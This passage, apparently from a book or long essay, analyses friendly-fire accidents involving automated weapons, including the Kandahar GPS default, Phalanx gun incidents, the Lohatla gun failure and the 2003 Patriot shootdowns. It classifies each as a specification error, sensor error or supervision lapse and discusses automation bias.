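According to StrategyPage, the Pentagon responded that troops needed more training with their equipment. The controller had misunderstood his receiver, and an hour's instruction on battery changes might have saved eight or nine lives. But training is only a partial answer, because he was directing aircraft during a firefight, when a battery is most likely to run down and a person is least likely to remember how the receiver behaves after its battery is replaced.

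The change of format probably made the mistake harder to notice. Suppose the target's latitude was 31° 45′ 36″, or 31.760° in decimals, and the controller was one kilometre to the south, at 31.751°. Someone who had just seen "31 45 36" would have no obvious reason to suspect "31.751". In the original format his own latitude would have read 31° 45′ 04″, and he might have noticed that the last two digits had changed. A prominent label reading "your position" would have been better still. A receiver that returned to its previous screen after a battery change would have avoided this mistake, but might have left an old target on display.

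The strongest criticism is of the default value, the one a device uses when nobody has chosen another. The receiver's own position is an excellent default for navigation, because a soldier who switches on a receiver usually wants to know where he is. It is about the worst possible default for targeting, because it directs the bomb at the sender. It is also a valid coordinate in the right part of the country, so the bomber's crew has no reason to question it and the bomb's guidance system will accept it. A blank screen would have forced the controller to enter the target again. Even a row of zeros would have been safer, since that point is in the Atlantic off West Africa and a crew over Afghanistan would have queried it.

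So the default deserves more of the blame than the user, though it became dangerous only when people used a navigation aid for a second purpose. The Mark 24 torpedo's depth limit had the same weakness, and the Navy reversed it before giving the torpedo to submarines. Nobody seems to have made the equivalent change to the receiver. If The War Zone's account is right, the B-52 accident in 1991 also involved a default, because a radar that the library could not classify more precisely was given the hostile label "AAA" rather than "unknown".

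### Comparing the target with the sender

Let $c$ be the requested target, $p$ the sender's position and $d$ the smallest distance at which friendly troops are reasonably safe. The obvious check is to hold the bomb and ask for confirmation if

$$|c - p| < d.$$

According to military officials cited by The Christian Science Monitor, friendly forces should be at least a quarter of a mile (about 400 metres) from a bomb of this size. At Kandahar the distance between $c$ and $p$ was nearly zero, so almost any value of $d$ would have triggered the check.

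To compare the target's position with the controller's, a device or crew must have both. The receiver had its own position, but if the controller read the target coordinates out over the radio, it had no record of which numbers he sent. The bomber had the target coordinates but needed a separate report of the controller's position. Requests for close air support usually give friendly troops' direction and distance from the target, such as "one kilometre south". That would not have exposed the mistake, because an error in the target shifts the troops' supposed position with it, so the crew needed the soldiers' actual coordinates.

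A flat ban would also do harm, because troops about to be overrun sometimes ask for bombs very close to their own position, and they may be right to. That is a good reason to demand confirmation instead of refusing the request. The check is also narrow, since it would not have protected a second friendly unit a kilometre from the controller, or a village whose coordinates differed from the target's by one mistyped digit.

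Scharre argues that having a person authorise each attack creates a "natural fail-safe", because the person can stop a weapon that starts to go wrong. Kandahar is partly a counterexample. A controller chose the target and a bomber crew agreed to drop the bomb, but the crew were approving coordinates that looked fine. The case does support his other claim, that human authorisation limits how far the damage can spread. The error destroyed one position with one bomb, and the next bomb needed another request.

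## Automatic guns that fired on friends, 1982 to 2007

Every bomb at Kandahar needed a separate request, but a ship has no time for requests when a missile is approaching just above the waves. So in 1980 the US Navy began installing Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that can find a target, open fire and stop by itself. Phalanx guns killed an American officer in 1989, hit an American battleship in 1991 and shot down an American jet in 1996. Lists of these accidents often include two army guns as well: the American Sergeant York, whose most famous failures are hard to verify, and a South African gun that killed nine soldiers in 2007.

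### How Phalanx closes the loop

Phalanx carries its gun, radars and computer on a single mount. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), it works without help from the ship's other systems. An engagement has six steps.

1. The search radar sweeps the area around the ship and measures the distance, direction and speed of whatever returns an echo.
2. The computer tests whether the object is moving fast enough, and heading close enough to the ship, to be a threat.
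3. The gun swings towards the object, and a second radar tracks it so that the computer can predict where it will be when the shells arrive.
4. The gun fires. The versions in these accidents fired 3,000 rounds a minute, or 50 a second.
5. The tracking radar follows the outgoing shells as well as the target, and the computer corrects the aim.
6. The computer judges whether it has destroyed the target, and the gun ceases fire and goes back to searching.

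The threat test needs only a little geometry. If an object at distance $r$ is flying at an angle $\varphi$ away from the line to the ship, and holds its course, it will pass the ship at a distance of

$$d = r\sin\varphi.$$

To use invented limits as an example, the gun might fire at anything that approaches faster than 150 metres per second and would pass within 200 metres. An object 3 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres per second and 3 degrees off the line, would pass at 157 metres, so the gun fires. At 10 degrees off the line, it would pass at 521 metres, so the gun does not fire. A friendly jet flying low over the ship meets both conditions, just as a missile does. The early Phalanx had neither an IFF interrogator nor a camera to tell them apart.

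A US Navy training text on Navy Advancement calls the fifth step, closed-loop spotting, the gun's main technical achievement. If the shells pass 2 milliradians to the left of a target 1,500 metres away, a miss of 3 metres, the computer moves the aim 2 milliradians to the right. This is negative feedback, as in a homing torpedo. It brings the shells closer to whatever the gun is tracking, but does not check whether the gun should be shooting at that object or what lies behind it.

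### The seconds left for a person

Military Machine, an enthusiasts' website, estimates that an engagement with an ordinary anti-ship missile lasts 6 to 8 seconds from first detection. The source is weak and the figure is rough, but the scale is right. A missile at 550 miles per hour covers only 1.5 to 2 kilometres in that time.

A Phalanx crew can keep the gun in manual mode, so that it fires only when someone tells it to, or leave it in automatic and override it if it starts to go wrong. The override gives limited protection, because an operator who takes two seconds to notice a wrong target and react has already let the gun fire 100 rounds. Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a system can do before a person can correct it, which depends on how dangerous the task is and how long the correction takes. When Phalanx is used in automatic mode, people exercise most of their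 control before the engagement, when they decide whether to switch that mode on.

Keeping an automatic gun in manual to avoid mistaken fire can leave a ship less protected against a real attack. In May 1987, two missiles from an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS *Stark* in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. Her captain, Glenn Brindel, said afterwards that the crew normally kept Phalanx in manual because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile. According to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, the crew were switching it to automatic when the first missile exploded.

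Brindel had a good reason to keep the gun in manual. The rules in force treated Iraqi aircraft as friendly, and the great majority of aircraft that came near an American ship in the Gulf meant it no harm. Manual mode protected friendly aircraft if the crew's supervision lapsed, but such a lapse could also leave the ship undefended. The crew needed enough warning to change the mode, and they learned of the missile only when a lookout saw it.

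### USS *Iwo Jima*, October 1989

On 11 October 1989 the amphibious ships *El Paso* and *Iwo Jima* were on a gunnery exercise about 80 miles southeast of Norfolk, Virginia. Shells or fragments from *El Paso*'s Phalanx struck *Iwo Jima*, killing its navigator, Lieutenant Commander Timothy Kirtley, and injuring another sailor.

The Navy's first statement mentioned only "unidentified objects" from the gun. According to the usual account, which is second-hand, *El Paso*'s gun had already hit a target drone. As the drone fell towards the sea, the gun still treated it as a threat and fired again, and some of the shells hit *Iwo Jima*'s bridge.

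If that is right, the gun detected its target correctly. The falling drone was a real object, still moving fast and perhaps still approaching. A gun that stopped firing at the first hit would be unsafe in a different way, because a damaged missile can still reach a ship, which may be what happened to *Musson*.

The fall matters because it lowered the gun's aim. Suppose the gun is 15 metres above the water and the drone is 1,500 metres away. When the drone is at 150 metres, the barrels point about 5 degrees upwards, and shells that miss pass far above any ship a little beyond it. When the drone drops to 20 metres, the barrels point only about 0.2 degrees upwards, and shells that miss cross the sea at the height of a ship. The first burst could therefore have been safe for *Iwo Jima* and the second lethal, even though the target and the criterion were the same.

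### USS *Missouri*, February 1991

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship *Missouri* was off Kuwait, shelling Iraqi positions, with the frigate *Jarrett* two to three miles off her port side. *Missouri* launched chaff, a cloud of reflective strips that gives a radar-guided missile a false target. *Jarrett*'s Phalanx, in automatic mode, fired a short burst at the chaff, and some of the rounds hit *Missouri*.

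According to the US Department of Defense's *Friendly-fire Incidents*, *Missouri*'s former executive officer estimated that four rounds struck the ship. Most had lost nearly all their energy and left dents, but one went through thin metal and crossed a guest cabin. There were no casualties.

According to the official account, the burst came during the engagement in which the British destroyer *Gloucester* shot down an Iraqi Silkworm missile. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* separates the two events. In its version, *Gloucester* destroyed the missile before dawn, and *Jarrett*'s gun did not fire because the missile was out of its range. That afternoon, after *Gloucester* had left, the crew of the destroyer *Exeter* saw smoke ashore and warned that another missile was probably coming. There was no missile, and the smoke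 came from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up. *Missouri* launched chaff in response to the warning, and *Jarrett*'s gun fired at the chaff.

The War Zone's sequence is more convincing because it accounts for which ships were present and why *Jarrett* held fire the first time. It also adds a human mistake at the start, although warning the other ships was surely the right response to a possible missile launch.

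It is less clear whether the gun misread the chaff. Air resistance slows the strips almost at once, and the cloud then drifts with the wind, so a speed test meant for missiles should reject it. The radar may have picked up the chaff just after launch, while it was still moving fast, in which case the gun correctly measured something that nobody wanted it to shoot. Or the radar or computer may have got the speed wrong, which would be a sensor error. The Department of Defense writes that the gun "malfunctioned", but gives no cause beyond "for some reason".

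Either way, *Missouri* was behind the chaff. The battleship was about 270 metres long, so from two to three miles away its side filled 3 to 5 degrees of *Jarrett*'s horizon. Before the gun fired, an operator on *Jarrett* could have known that a friendly ship lay in that direction, and could have kept the gun in manual or barred it from firing into that arc. But few crews would have wanted to restrict the gun with a missile apparently on its way.

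### A friend the gun never measured

In the earlier definition of a specification error, the weapon measures a friend $f$ and attacks it because $m(f) \in C$. The hits on *Iwo Jima* and *Missouri* don't fit this definition, because the guns were shooting at a drone and a cloud of chaff, and the ships were behind them. *El Paso*'s crew wanted to hit the drone, so it was in the set $T$ of intended targets as well as meeting the criterion, and by that test the gun made no error.

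The missing condition concerns the shells. Let $R(x)$ be the region that shells may reach when the gun fires at $x$. The crew would like the gun to fire only if

$$x \in T \quad\text{and}\quad R(x) \text{ contains no friend}.$$

The gun's rule, $m(x) \in C$, approximates the first half and leaves out the second. Changing $C$ cannot fix this as long as $m(x)$ describes only the target, because the same drone on the same path is safe to shoot when the sea behind it is empty and unsafe when a ship is there. IFF would not help unless someone also queried the ships in the background. The omission still counts as a specification error in the broad sense, since the firing instruction allowed something its users did not want.

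Naval guns commonly have a simple version of the missing condition. Fixed stops or switches keep them from firing into their own ship's masts and decks, which never move relative to the gun. A similar safeguard for other ships needs their current positions, because those ships move.

A flat ban on firing towards friends would be a mistake in combat. If a real missile had been flying between *Jarrett* and *Missouri*, stopping it would have justified hitting the battleship with a few spent 20-millimetre shells. The right rule has to compare the harm from the missile with the harm to friendly ships, and an early Phalanx had no information about the harm to friendly ships. The 1989 exercise was an easier case because there was no attack to stop. The organisers could have kept every ship well clear of the drone's path, including the path it would take after being hit.

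### *Yūgiri* and the A-6, June 1996

On 4 June 1996 an American A-6E Intruder was towing a target past the Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri*, about 1,500 miles west of Hawaii. The ship's crew was supposed to identify the jet, find the target behind it and fire at the target with live ammunition. *Yūgiri*'s Phalanx gun shot down the jet instead. Both airmen ejected, and a boat from *Yūgiri* picked them up within minutes.

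The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* says the jet was flying at 700 feet and 340 knots in clear weather. American officials said it was towing the target about 2.5 miles behind it, but a Japanese defence official told Reuters that the cable was 100 metres long.

At 340 knots, or 175 metres per second, a target 2.5 miles behind the jet passes any point about 23 seconds after it, while a target 100 metres behind passes about 0.6 seconds after it. With the short cable, the crew would have had almost no chance to separate the two, and even a correctly aimed burst could have hit the jet. The American figure of 2.5 miles is easier to believe because it makes sense for such a test. If the gun could reach 2 kilometres and the jet flew straight over the ship, the jet would leave the gun's reach at almost the same moment as the target entered it.

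Early reports blamed a mechanical failure in the gun, but The War Zone writes that investigators then found human error. According to the usual summary of that finding, an officer gave the order to fire before the jet was out of range.

Nothing suggests that the radar misread anything. The jet was a low, fast aircraft, which Phalanx is designed to shoot down, and the gun tracked it well enough to set it on fire. The target had the same course, speed and height as the jet, so a test of speed and course could not distinguish the two. A rule to ignore the leading object would have worked in this exercise but been disastrous against two missiles.

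*Yūgiri*'s attack therefore resulted from a specification error that human supervision was supposed to compensate for. The organisers knew that a friendly aircraft would meet the criterion and relied on the crew's timing to protect it. The gun was aiming at the A-6 itself, whereas *Missouri* was a bystander in the line of fire. A camera might have helped, since the crew had time to look. *Last line of defense*, by the gun's maker, RTX, describes control stations on the later Block 1B version that let operators see and identify a target before firing.

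### The Sergeant York and the latrine fan

The US Army wanted the M247 Sergeant York to protect its tanks from helicopters and low-flying aircraft. Ford Aerospace put two 40-millimetre guns on an older tank's chassis and aimed them with a radar adapted from the F-16 fighter. Two stories about it are now standard examples of an automated weapon aiming at an absurd target.

In the first story, Ford demonstrated a prototype to American and British officers and members of Congress at Fort Bliss, Texas, in February 1982. When the crew switched on the computer, the guns swung towards the reviewing stand, and several guests suffered minor injuries as they jumped for cover. Technicians worked on the vehicle and tried again, but it fired into the ground 300 metres ahead. A Ford manager blamed water that had got into the electronics when someone washed the vehicle. This version appears in Extreme Juxtaposition's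 *M247 Sergeant York (nonfiction)*, which reproduces a Wikipedia article.

The other story is that the gun locked on to the exhaust fan of a latrine. Its details change from one telling to the next:

- Today I Found Out's *Forgotten History* (2017) has the gun ignore a passing drone and classify the fan as a low-priority, slow-moving target.
- Defense Media Network places this in a late round of tests in the American southwest, while Extreme Juxtaposition attributes it to an early production vehicle.
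- A modelling-forum thread by Allen, Scarred and Photoguy1 (2016) moves the fan to a generator and the incident to Fort Bliss, in front of senior officers, so that the two stories become one.

In another retelling, the fan is on a trailer full of monitoring equipment. None of these accounts is first-hand, and all of them may come from one or two hostile press reports, so their number adds little to their credibility.

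The fan story is at least technically plausible. A hovering helicopter is not going anywhere, so a radar that picks out moving targets has to detect its spinning rotor. A surface moving towards the radar at speed $v$ shifts the frequency of the echo by

$$\Delta f = \frac{2v}{\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength. With a wavelength of 3 centimetres, a rotor tip moving at 200 metres per second produces a shift of about 13 kilohertz, and the tip of a small fan moving at 30 metres per second produces about 2 kilohertz. A criterion that accepted any spinning object would accept both, and one that required a large shift would reject the fan. If it happened, the lock was probably a specification error, with a latrine in the place of the friend.

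There is better evidence for the gun's ordinary failures. Defense Media Network reports that the Pentagon's new operational testing office judged its reliability inadequate, and that a critic in Congress accused the Army of fitting target drones with radar reflectors to make them easier to find. A forum post by Wang, drawing partly on a 1989 work by McNaugher, gives reaction times of 10 to 11 seconds against hovering helicopters and 11 to 19 seconds against fast targets. A jet flying at 250 metres per second covers about 2.8 to 4.8 kilometres in those 11 to 19 seconds. The radar also had trouble distinguishing helicopters from trees, and the gun barrels obstructed it at high elevations. The Pentagon cancelled the programme in 1985.

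The Sergeant York was a poor gun, but there is no good evidence that it shot at its own side. Even in the popular version of the demonstration, the gun only pointed at the guests. The cause could have been a wet circuit, which would be a sensor error or a control fault, or a strong echo from the stand, which would be a specification error. Without an engineer's report, the case cannot support a conclusion about badly specified objectives.

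### Lohatla, 12 October 2007

The South African accident killed more people than all the Phalanx cases together. It happened at the army's Combat Training Centre at Lohatla, in the Northern Cape, on the first day the battery used live ammunition in the exercise. Defence minister Mosiuoa Lekota gave parliament the main facts in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (2007).

Eight twin-barrelled 35-millimetre Oerlikon anti-aircraft guns stood in a line, 20 metres apart and facing the same way, firing at ground targets 1,500 to 2,000 metres away. In the guns' electric mode, a computer keeps the barrels within boundaries the crew has set, while in manual mode the crew aims at the target and clamps the barrels in position. That morning the crews had set all eight guns to manual.

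The gun at the right-hand end stopped firing. Technicians repaired it while the other guns kept firing, which was normal practice. When its crew resumed, the gun swung all the way to the left, pointing along the line of guns, and one barrel fired a burst. The shells hit the next gun and soldiers at the guns beyond it. Nine soldiers died and 15 were injured.

The first press reports were far more dramatic. Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis (2007), in *9 killed in army horror*, described a gun that swung wildly and fired hundreds of shells until its magazines were empty, while an officer risked her life trying to stop it. Lekota said it fired 15 to 20 shells in under a second, and the Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) reports that he put the time at an eighth of a second. Three months later, Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*, wrote that the gun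 fired eight shells in two seconds.

These figures don't match the gun's rate of fire. Each barrel fires about 550 rounds a minute, or roughly nine a second, so 15 to 20 shells would take about two seconds and eight shells just under one. In an eighth of a second, a barrel could fire only one shell. The figures have probably been mixed up, and the burst most likely lasted one or two seconds. Whichever figure is right, nobody could have reached the gun and stopped it in time.

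#### Software or a broken pin

Within days, Richard Young, an electronics engineer who ran a defence company, told ITWeb that he could not believe the fault was purely mechanical. His company had worked on upgrades to South Africa's air-defence artillery in the 1990s, and he had seen a gun go out of control several times during trials. The testers had strung a rope between two steel poles to stop it from swinging, but it eventually knocked the poles down. Young had also heard that Oerlikon considered this model unsuitable for fully automatic control. South Africa had automated the guns anyway, without Oerlikon's help because of an arms embargo. He suspected bad software combined with missing safeguards.

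*Lekota* (Semono, 2008) reports that the army's board of inquiry, under the retired general Johan Jooste, instead found a broken connection on gun 124 between the lever that selects hand or motor drive and the gearbox that turns the gun from side to side. Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. The same kind of pin had failed in another country, and the manufacturer had not told South Africa. A police investigation also found a mechanical cause and no sign of negligence.

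The mechanical explanation has better evidence, because investigators had a broken part and found similar damage on other guns. Young's observations were about ten years old, and the crews were not using the computerised mode. But the two accounts overlap, because a broken linkage may leave the lever in the "hand" position while the gearbox is still connected to the motor. A gun that its crew believes to be on manual may then turn under power. Alternatively, the gearbox may have been connected to nothing, and the recoil of one barrel, which sits to the side of the mount's centre, may have pushed the gun round.

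The sheared pin cannot fully explain the deaths, because ten guns had sheared pins and only one is known to have swung round and killed people. The clamp should also have held the barrels still. After the board reported, Young argued that end-stops, which physically limit how far a gun can turn, had apparently not been in place, and he called that negligence. According to Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT*, an opposition party raised a similar question about the gun's static safety pins and complained that a later defence minister, Lindiwe Sisulu, had still not released the full findings.

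Responsibility is just as unsettled. The soldiers' union, quoted in Sowetan's *Doubts over weapons safety* (2007), blamed age and poor maintenance. Engineering News' *SA air defence artillery to be upgraded by German group* supports the union's point about age, reporting that the army acquired the original guns in 1963 and upgraded 48 of them in 1990. Lekota stressed that the manufacturer had not disclosed the earlier failure or explained how to maintain the pins. The board recommended a redesign, new acceptance tests and, until then, training without live ammunition.

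#### Why it may be a control fault

The crew had aimed the gun by hand at a target on the ground. The board found that the gun failed to hold that direction, which makes this a control fault, like the steering failure of *Tang*'s last torpedo. No radar had selected the soldiers to the gun's left, and no measurement of them had met a targeting criterion.

That classification would probably hold even if Young were right about the software. A program that sends a false command to the motor has failed to carry out the aiming instruction. Lohatla would be a specification error only if the computer had treated the neighbouring guns as targets, or had correctly followed a rule that allowed the gun to turn across them, and nobody has produced evidence of either. Lohatla often appears in discussions of "killer robots" because the gun was computerised, but a gun with no computer could have killed the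 same nine people if its traverse had come loose while it was firing.

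## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In March 2003, American soldiers shot down a British Tornado jet over Kuwait because their radar screen showed it as an incoming missile and they believed the screen. They had about a minute to decide, whereas nobody could have stopped the gun at Lohatla in the second or two that it fired.

Patriot is the US Army's main surface-to-air missile system. It entered service in the early 1980s as a defence against aircraft, but after the Gulf War of 1991 the Army used it mostly against ballistic missiles, which travel unpowered on a high arc for most of their flight. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. In a third incident, an American jet attacked a Patriot battery.

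The full American investigations are secret. The best public account of any of the three incidents is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a six-page summary of the air force's inquiry.

### From a track to a symbol

Patriot's radar follows each object in its view, and a computer turns the echoes into a track, a running estimate of the object's position, speed and course. The computer compares the track with stored descriptions of threats and puts a matching symbol on the operators' screen. For example, a ballistic missile falls steeply and very fast, while an anti-radiation missile descends towards a radar, which may be the battery's own. The computer also factors in whether the object has answered an identification friend or foe (IFF) query.

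In the notation for target criteria, $m(x)$ here is a list of speed, height, angle of descent, heading and IFF reply. Let $C_1, C_2, \ldots, C_n$ be the sets of measurements that fit each known type of anti-radiation missile. The programmers had tried to cover the many types available around the world, so the criterion was roughly

$$C = C_1 \cup C_2 \cup \dots \cup C_n.$$

Each added type can only make $C$ larger. If Iraq had only the first two types, the others gave a battery in Kuwait no extra protection, but each was another description that a friendly aircraft might fit.

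A simple test can be even broader. Suppose one missile dives fast from a great height and another approaches slowly at a medium height. A test that accepts every speed and every height between those two will also accept a slow object at a great height, such as an airliner starting its descent. It is unclear whether Patriot's programmers wrote the test this way, but the inquiry found the criteria "very broad".

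Patriot has two main modes. In automatic mode, it launches at any track that meets its conditions unless an operator stops it. In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to approve the launch.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reports that Patriot batteries in Iraq were assigned to stop ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. These fairly restrictive rules should have protected friendly jets well, but the protection depended on how the computer labeled them. If it gave a jet a missile's symbol, the rules allowed the crew to fire at it.

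### The loss of ZG710

In the early hours of 23 March, local time, two Tornados were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem, an air base in Kuwait. The second, ZG710, had just begun to descend and was at 17,938 feet when a Patriot missile hit it, killing both men aboard instantly.

The battery's crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the Tornado descended, its flight path met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and their screen showed one coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query and got no answer. The track now met every condition, so they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement permitted.

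IFF has several modes that can work at the same time, including the unencrypted Mode 1, which every Coalition aircraft in Iraq used, and the encrypted Mode 4. The battery's Mode 4 interrogator worked throughout the engagement, but the battery had no Mode 1 codes loaded.

Ground crew had checked the Tornado's Mode 4 equipment before engine start and found it working. A British missile unit that regularly queried departing aircraft logged no fault, and the navigator checked the switches at the proper times. Yet the inquiry found no firm evidence that ZG710 responded to any query during the mission. The most likely explanation is that the power supply to its IFF failed. Some failures of this kind gave no warning in the cockpit, so the airmen would not have known to use the procedures for returning without IFF.

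The battery's communications equipment was also still on the way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working alone, not that its missiles chose their own targets. Without data links, the crew knew little about the airspace beyond what their own radar showed.

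The Tornado was in the correct position and followed the published speeds and heights for a return to the base, but the planners who wrote them had not allowed for where the Patriot batteries were or the areas their missiles could reach.

### What would have saved the Tornado

The inquiry listed eight contributory factors without ranking them. Most of them suggest a change that might have prevented the attack.

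| Change | Probable effect |
|---|---|
| The Tornado gives a Mode 4 reply | No missile label and no attack |
| The criteria cover only missiles Iraq was known to have | Probably no missile label |
| The crew waits | The computer probably reclassifies the jet as its path changes |
| The battery has its data links | The crew is more likely to recognise a friend |
| The cockpit shows the IFF failure | The airmen can use the procedure for a failed IFF |
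| The return route allows for Patriot batteries | The jet may never come near the battery |
| The battery has Mode 1 codes | Possibly none |

The first row gives the inquiry's firmest conclusion, and the other Tornado's safe return lends it some support. ZG710 was the only aircraft the Royal Air Force lost in the war, so the leader of the pair returned, presumably after a similar descent with a working transponder. This comparison is weaker than the one between *Tang*'s last two torpedoes, because the two jets may have flown somewhat different paths.

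The missing Mode 1 codes probably mattered least. The Ministry of Defence said their absence made the accident more likely, which is true if only the Tornado's Mode 4 had failed. But if its IFF had lost all power, the jet could not have answered in any mode, and loading the codes would have made no difference.

The argument for waiting depends on how long the crew had. The British inquiry's figure is about a minute, long enough for a descending jet to change its path noticeably. Hawley (2007), of the Army Research Laboratory, puts the decision time at less than 10 seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a report on the Army's programme for fitting equipment to its soldiers. The two figures may be measured from different moments, such as the first sight of the track and the appearance of the missile symbol. The British figure is probably the better guide, because the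 inquiry had the jet's data recorder and witness statements, whereas Hawley mentions his in passing while discussing ballistic missiles. If Hawley is right, though, waiting would have helped much less.

Working identification equipment would have prevented this attack, and a tighter criterion or a better-informed operator probably would have too. Under the counterfactual test, the shootdown was therefore a sensor error, a specification error and a supervision lapse. These factors were also linked. The delay in the communications equipment left the crew without a wider view of the airspace, and the inquiry thought it might also explain why the battery had no Mode 1 codes.

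The inquiry wanted "much tauter" criteria, based on the weapons that Iraq was known to have. The broad criteria were defensible, because Iraq might have bought a missile that nobody knew about, and a narrower test could have left the battery open to it. Tighter criteria still seem right for a battery beneath a friendly air force's return route, although the same software might reasonably use wider limits elsewhere.

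### The F/A-18 and the attack on a battery

The second shootdown, on 2 April 2003, is harder to reconstruct. Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. Hawley reports that Patriot had classified the jet as a ballistic missile.

A descending jet can resemble an anti-radiation missile, but it should not resemble a ballistic one. If we ignore air resistance, a missile fired at 45 degrees at a target a distance $R$ away needs a launch speed of

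$$v = \sqrt{gR},$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. For a range of 150 kilometres, this is about 1,200 metres per second, and the missile comes down at the same speed. Air resistance slows a real missile, but it still falls much faster than a jet cruising at 250 metres per second.

The computer's track was probably wrong. Patriot radars can lose a track or match it with the wrong object, and Hawley mentions both faults as conditions like those in the war. If the system joined echoes from two objects into one track, it could have calculated a speed that neither object had. In one widely repeated account, the supposed ballistic missile was such a false track, the launchers were in automatic mode, and the interceptors homed on the jet because it was there. The Defense Science Board is more cautious and writes that there is often too little data to establish the exact causes.

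If the track was false, the attack was a sensor error. Supervision also failed, in that the operators lacked information that others might have supplied. Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and the Air Force's radar aircraft all monitored the same airspace, but the Board found that they could not reliably share their tracks or determine which tracks were of the same object. If the operators had known that only one system was detecting a missile, they would have had good reason to doubt that it was real.

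The third incident came between the two shootdowns. The Board states in a single sentence that the crew of a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery they believed to be an enemy missile system. According to the usual account, the aircraft was an F-16 whose pilot fired a HARM after receiving a warning that a radar had locked on to the jet. The missile damaged the battery's radar but hurt nobody.

The HARM homed on a working radar, as designed. Iraq had no Patriots, so correctly identifying the radar's type should have been enough to prevent the attack. Either the jet's equipment mislabelled the signal, which would be a sensor error, or the pilot did not know a friendly battery was there. The public evidence does not show which. The incident also shows that the Patriot crews' fear of anti-radiation missiles was reasonable, although this one came from their own side.

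### Nine missiles among 41,000 sorties

The Board reported that in about 30 days of war, Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Over the same period, Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties (individual flights), more than 4,000 for each of those missiles.

Two wrongful attacks in 41,000 sorties is a rate of

$$\frac{2}{41{,}000} = \frac{1}{20{,}500},$$

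or about 0.005 per cent. But the batteries made only 11 engagements in all, nine of missiles and two of friends, so the share that went wrong was

$$\frac{2}{11} \approx 18\%.$$

Both figures are correct. The first matters to a pilot before take-off, and the second to a commander who has just heard that a Patriot has fired.

The base rate connects them. Let $F$ be the number of friendly sorties, $q$ the chance that Patriot attacks any one of them, $E$ the number of enemy missiles and $d$ the chance that it engages each missile. The share of engagements that are attacks on friends is

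$$\frac{Fq}{Fq + Ed}.$$

With $F = 41{,}000$, $q = 1/20{,}500$, $E = 9$ and $d = 1$, this gives 18 per cent. To bring the share down to 1 per cent against the same nine missiles, $q$ would have to fall by a factor of 22, to about one in 451,000. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and everything else had stayed the same, the share would have been only 0.2 per cent, and the system would have seemed excellent despite having the same error rate.

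That is close to the Board's diagnosis. Patriot's operating procedure was "largely automatic", and operators were trained to trust the software. The Board thought such a design would be needed against heavy missile attacks, but Iraq fired few missiles and many friendly aircraft were flying.

IFF did not make up for the difference. The Board found that Mode 4 "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. If one sortie in a hundred had a silent transponder, there would have been 410 silent friendly flights, or about 46 for every enemy missile. Most silent aircraft do not fly like missiles, so the flight-profile test must have ruled out nearly all of them as targets.

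Two wrongful attacks in 41,000 sorties give only a rough measure of the risk. The risk varied between sorties, because some aircraft never went near a Patriot and others passed several. The Board estimated that the around 60 Patriot units in the field could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Two events are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. If wrongful attacks happen independently and at a constant rate, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about one in 170,000 sorties to one in 5,700.

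The 18 per cent figure also combines two kinds of alarm. All nine correct engagements were of ballistic missiles. The only track that American batteries engaged as an anti-radiation missile was ZG710. One case can't establish a rate, but it gives no reason to think that the anti-radiation symbol was as reliable as the ballistic one.

### Unwarranted trust

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, then the home of Army air defence, asked the Army Research Laboratory to look into the shootdowns. The operators' "lack of vigilance" and "absolute trust in automation" worried him. Hawley and his colleagues spent months reading the secret inquiry reports, interviewing people who knew the system, and watching crews train.

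Hawley traces most of the problem to decisions made long before the war. Patriot's designers automated one task after another and left the operators to handle whatever remained, without checking whether people could do it. The operators' job gradually changed from running the system to supervising it, but the Army kept training them as before.

The Army also had warnings from a series of operational tests, which had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks. Developers did not fully correct this in later versions, and the crews' training and procedures did not cover it. Everyone assumed that the operators would compensate for the software's known errors, but no test had checked whether they could.

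Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 encouraged a culture of "trusting the system without question". Crews trained largely on drills they could learn by rote, and the Army often gave key posts to inexperienced soldiers. The Army's own inquiry considered Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such limited training.

Hawley calls the result automation bias, an unjustified reliance on what the machine recommends. He reconstructed the causes afterward, so he could not establish how much each contributed. His account is convincing mainly because the test results predate the shootdowns and so were not inferred from the outcome.

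"Lack of vigilance" is a poor description of the crew that shot down the Tornado, though. They noticed the track, sent an IFF query and followed their rules, but had no reason to doubt the symbol. They might have doubted it if they had known that Iraq's air force was staying on the ground, since an anti-radiation missile normally needs an aircraft to launch it. But a crew with no data links, a few days into the war, could hardly have known that. Hawley himself warns against blaming the operators too much, since they had done what the Army trained them to do.

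### What the Army changed

Hawley's team mainly recommended redesigning the operators' role so that soldiers really made the decision to fire, and developing more expert crews. The Defense Science Board also called for more operator control, as well as a repair of Mode 4 and safe corridors for returning aircraft.

The Army responded with new software, called Post-Deployment Build 6, and a new Fire Coordination Center in the battalion command post. The center was meant to give a wider view of the airspace to the people deciding whether to fire. By adding it, the Army acknowledged that two soldiers in a van, looking at one battery's screen, could no longer make that decision alone.

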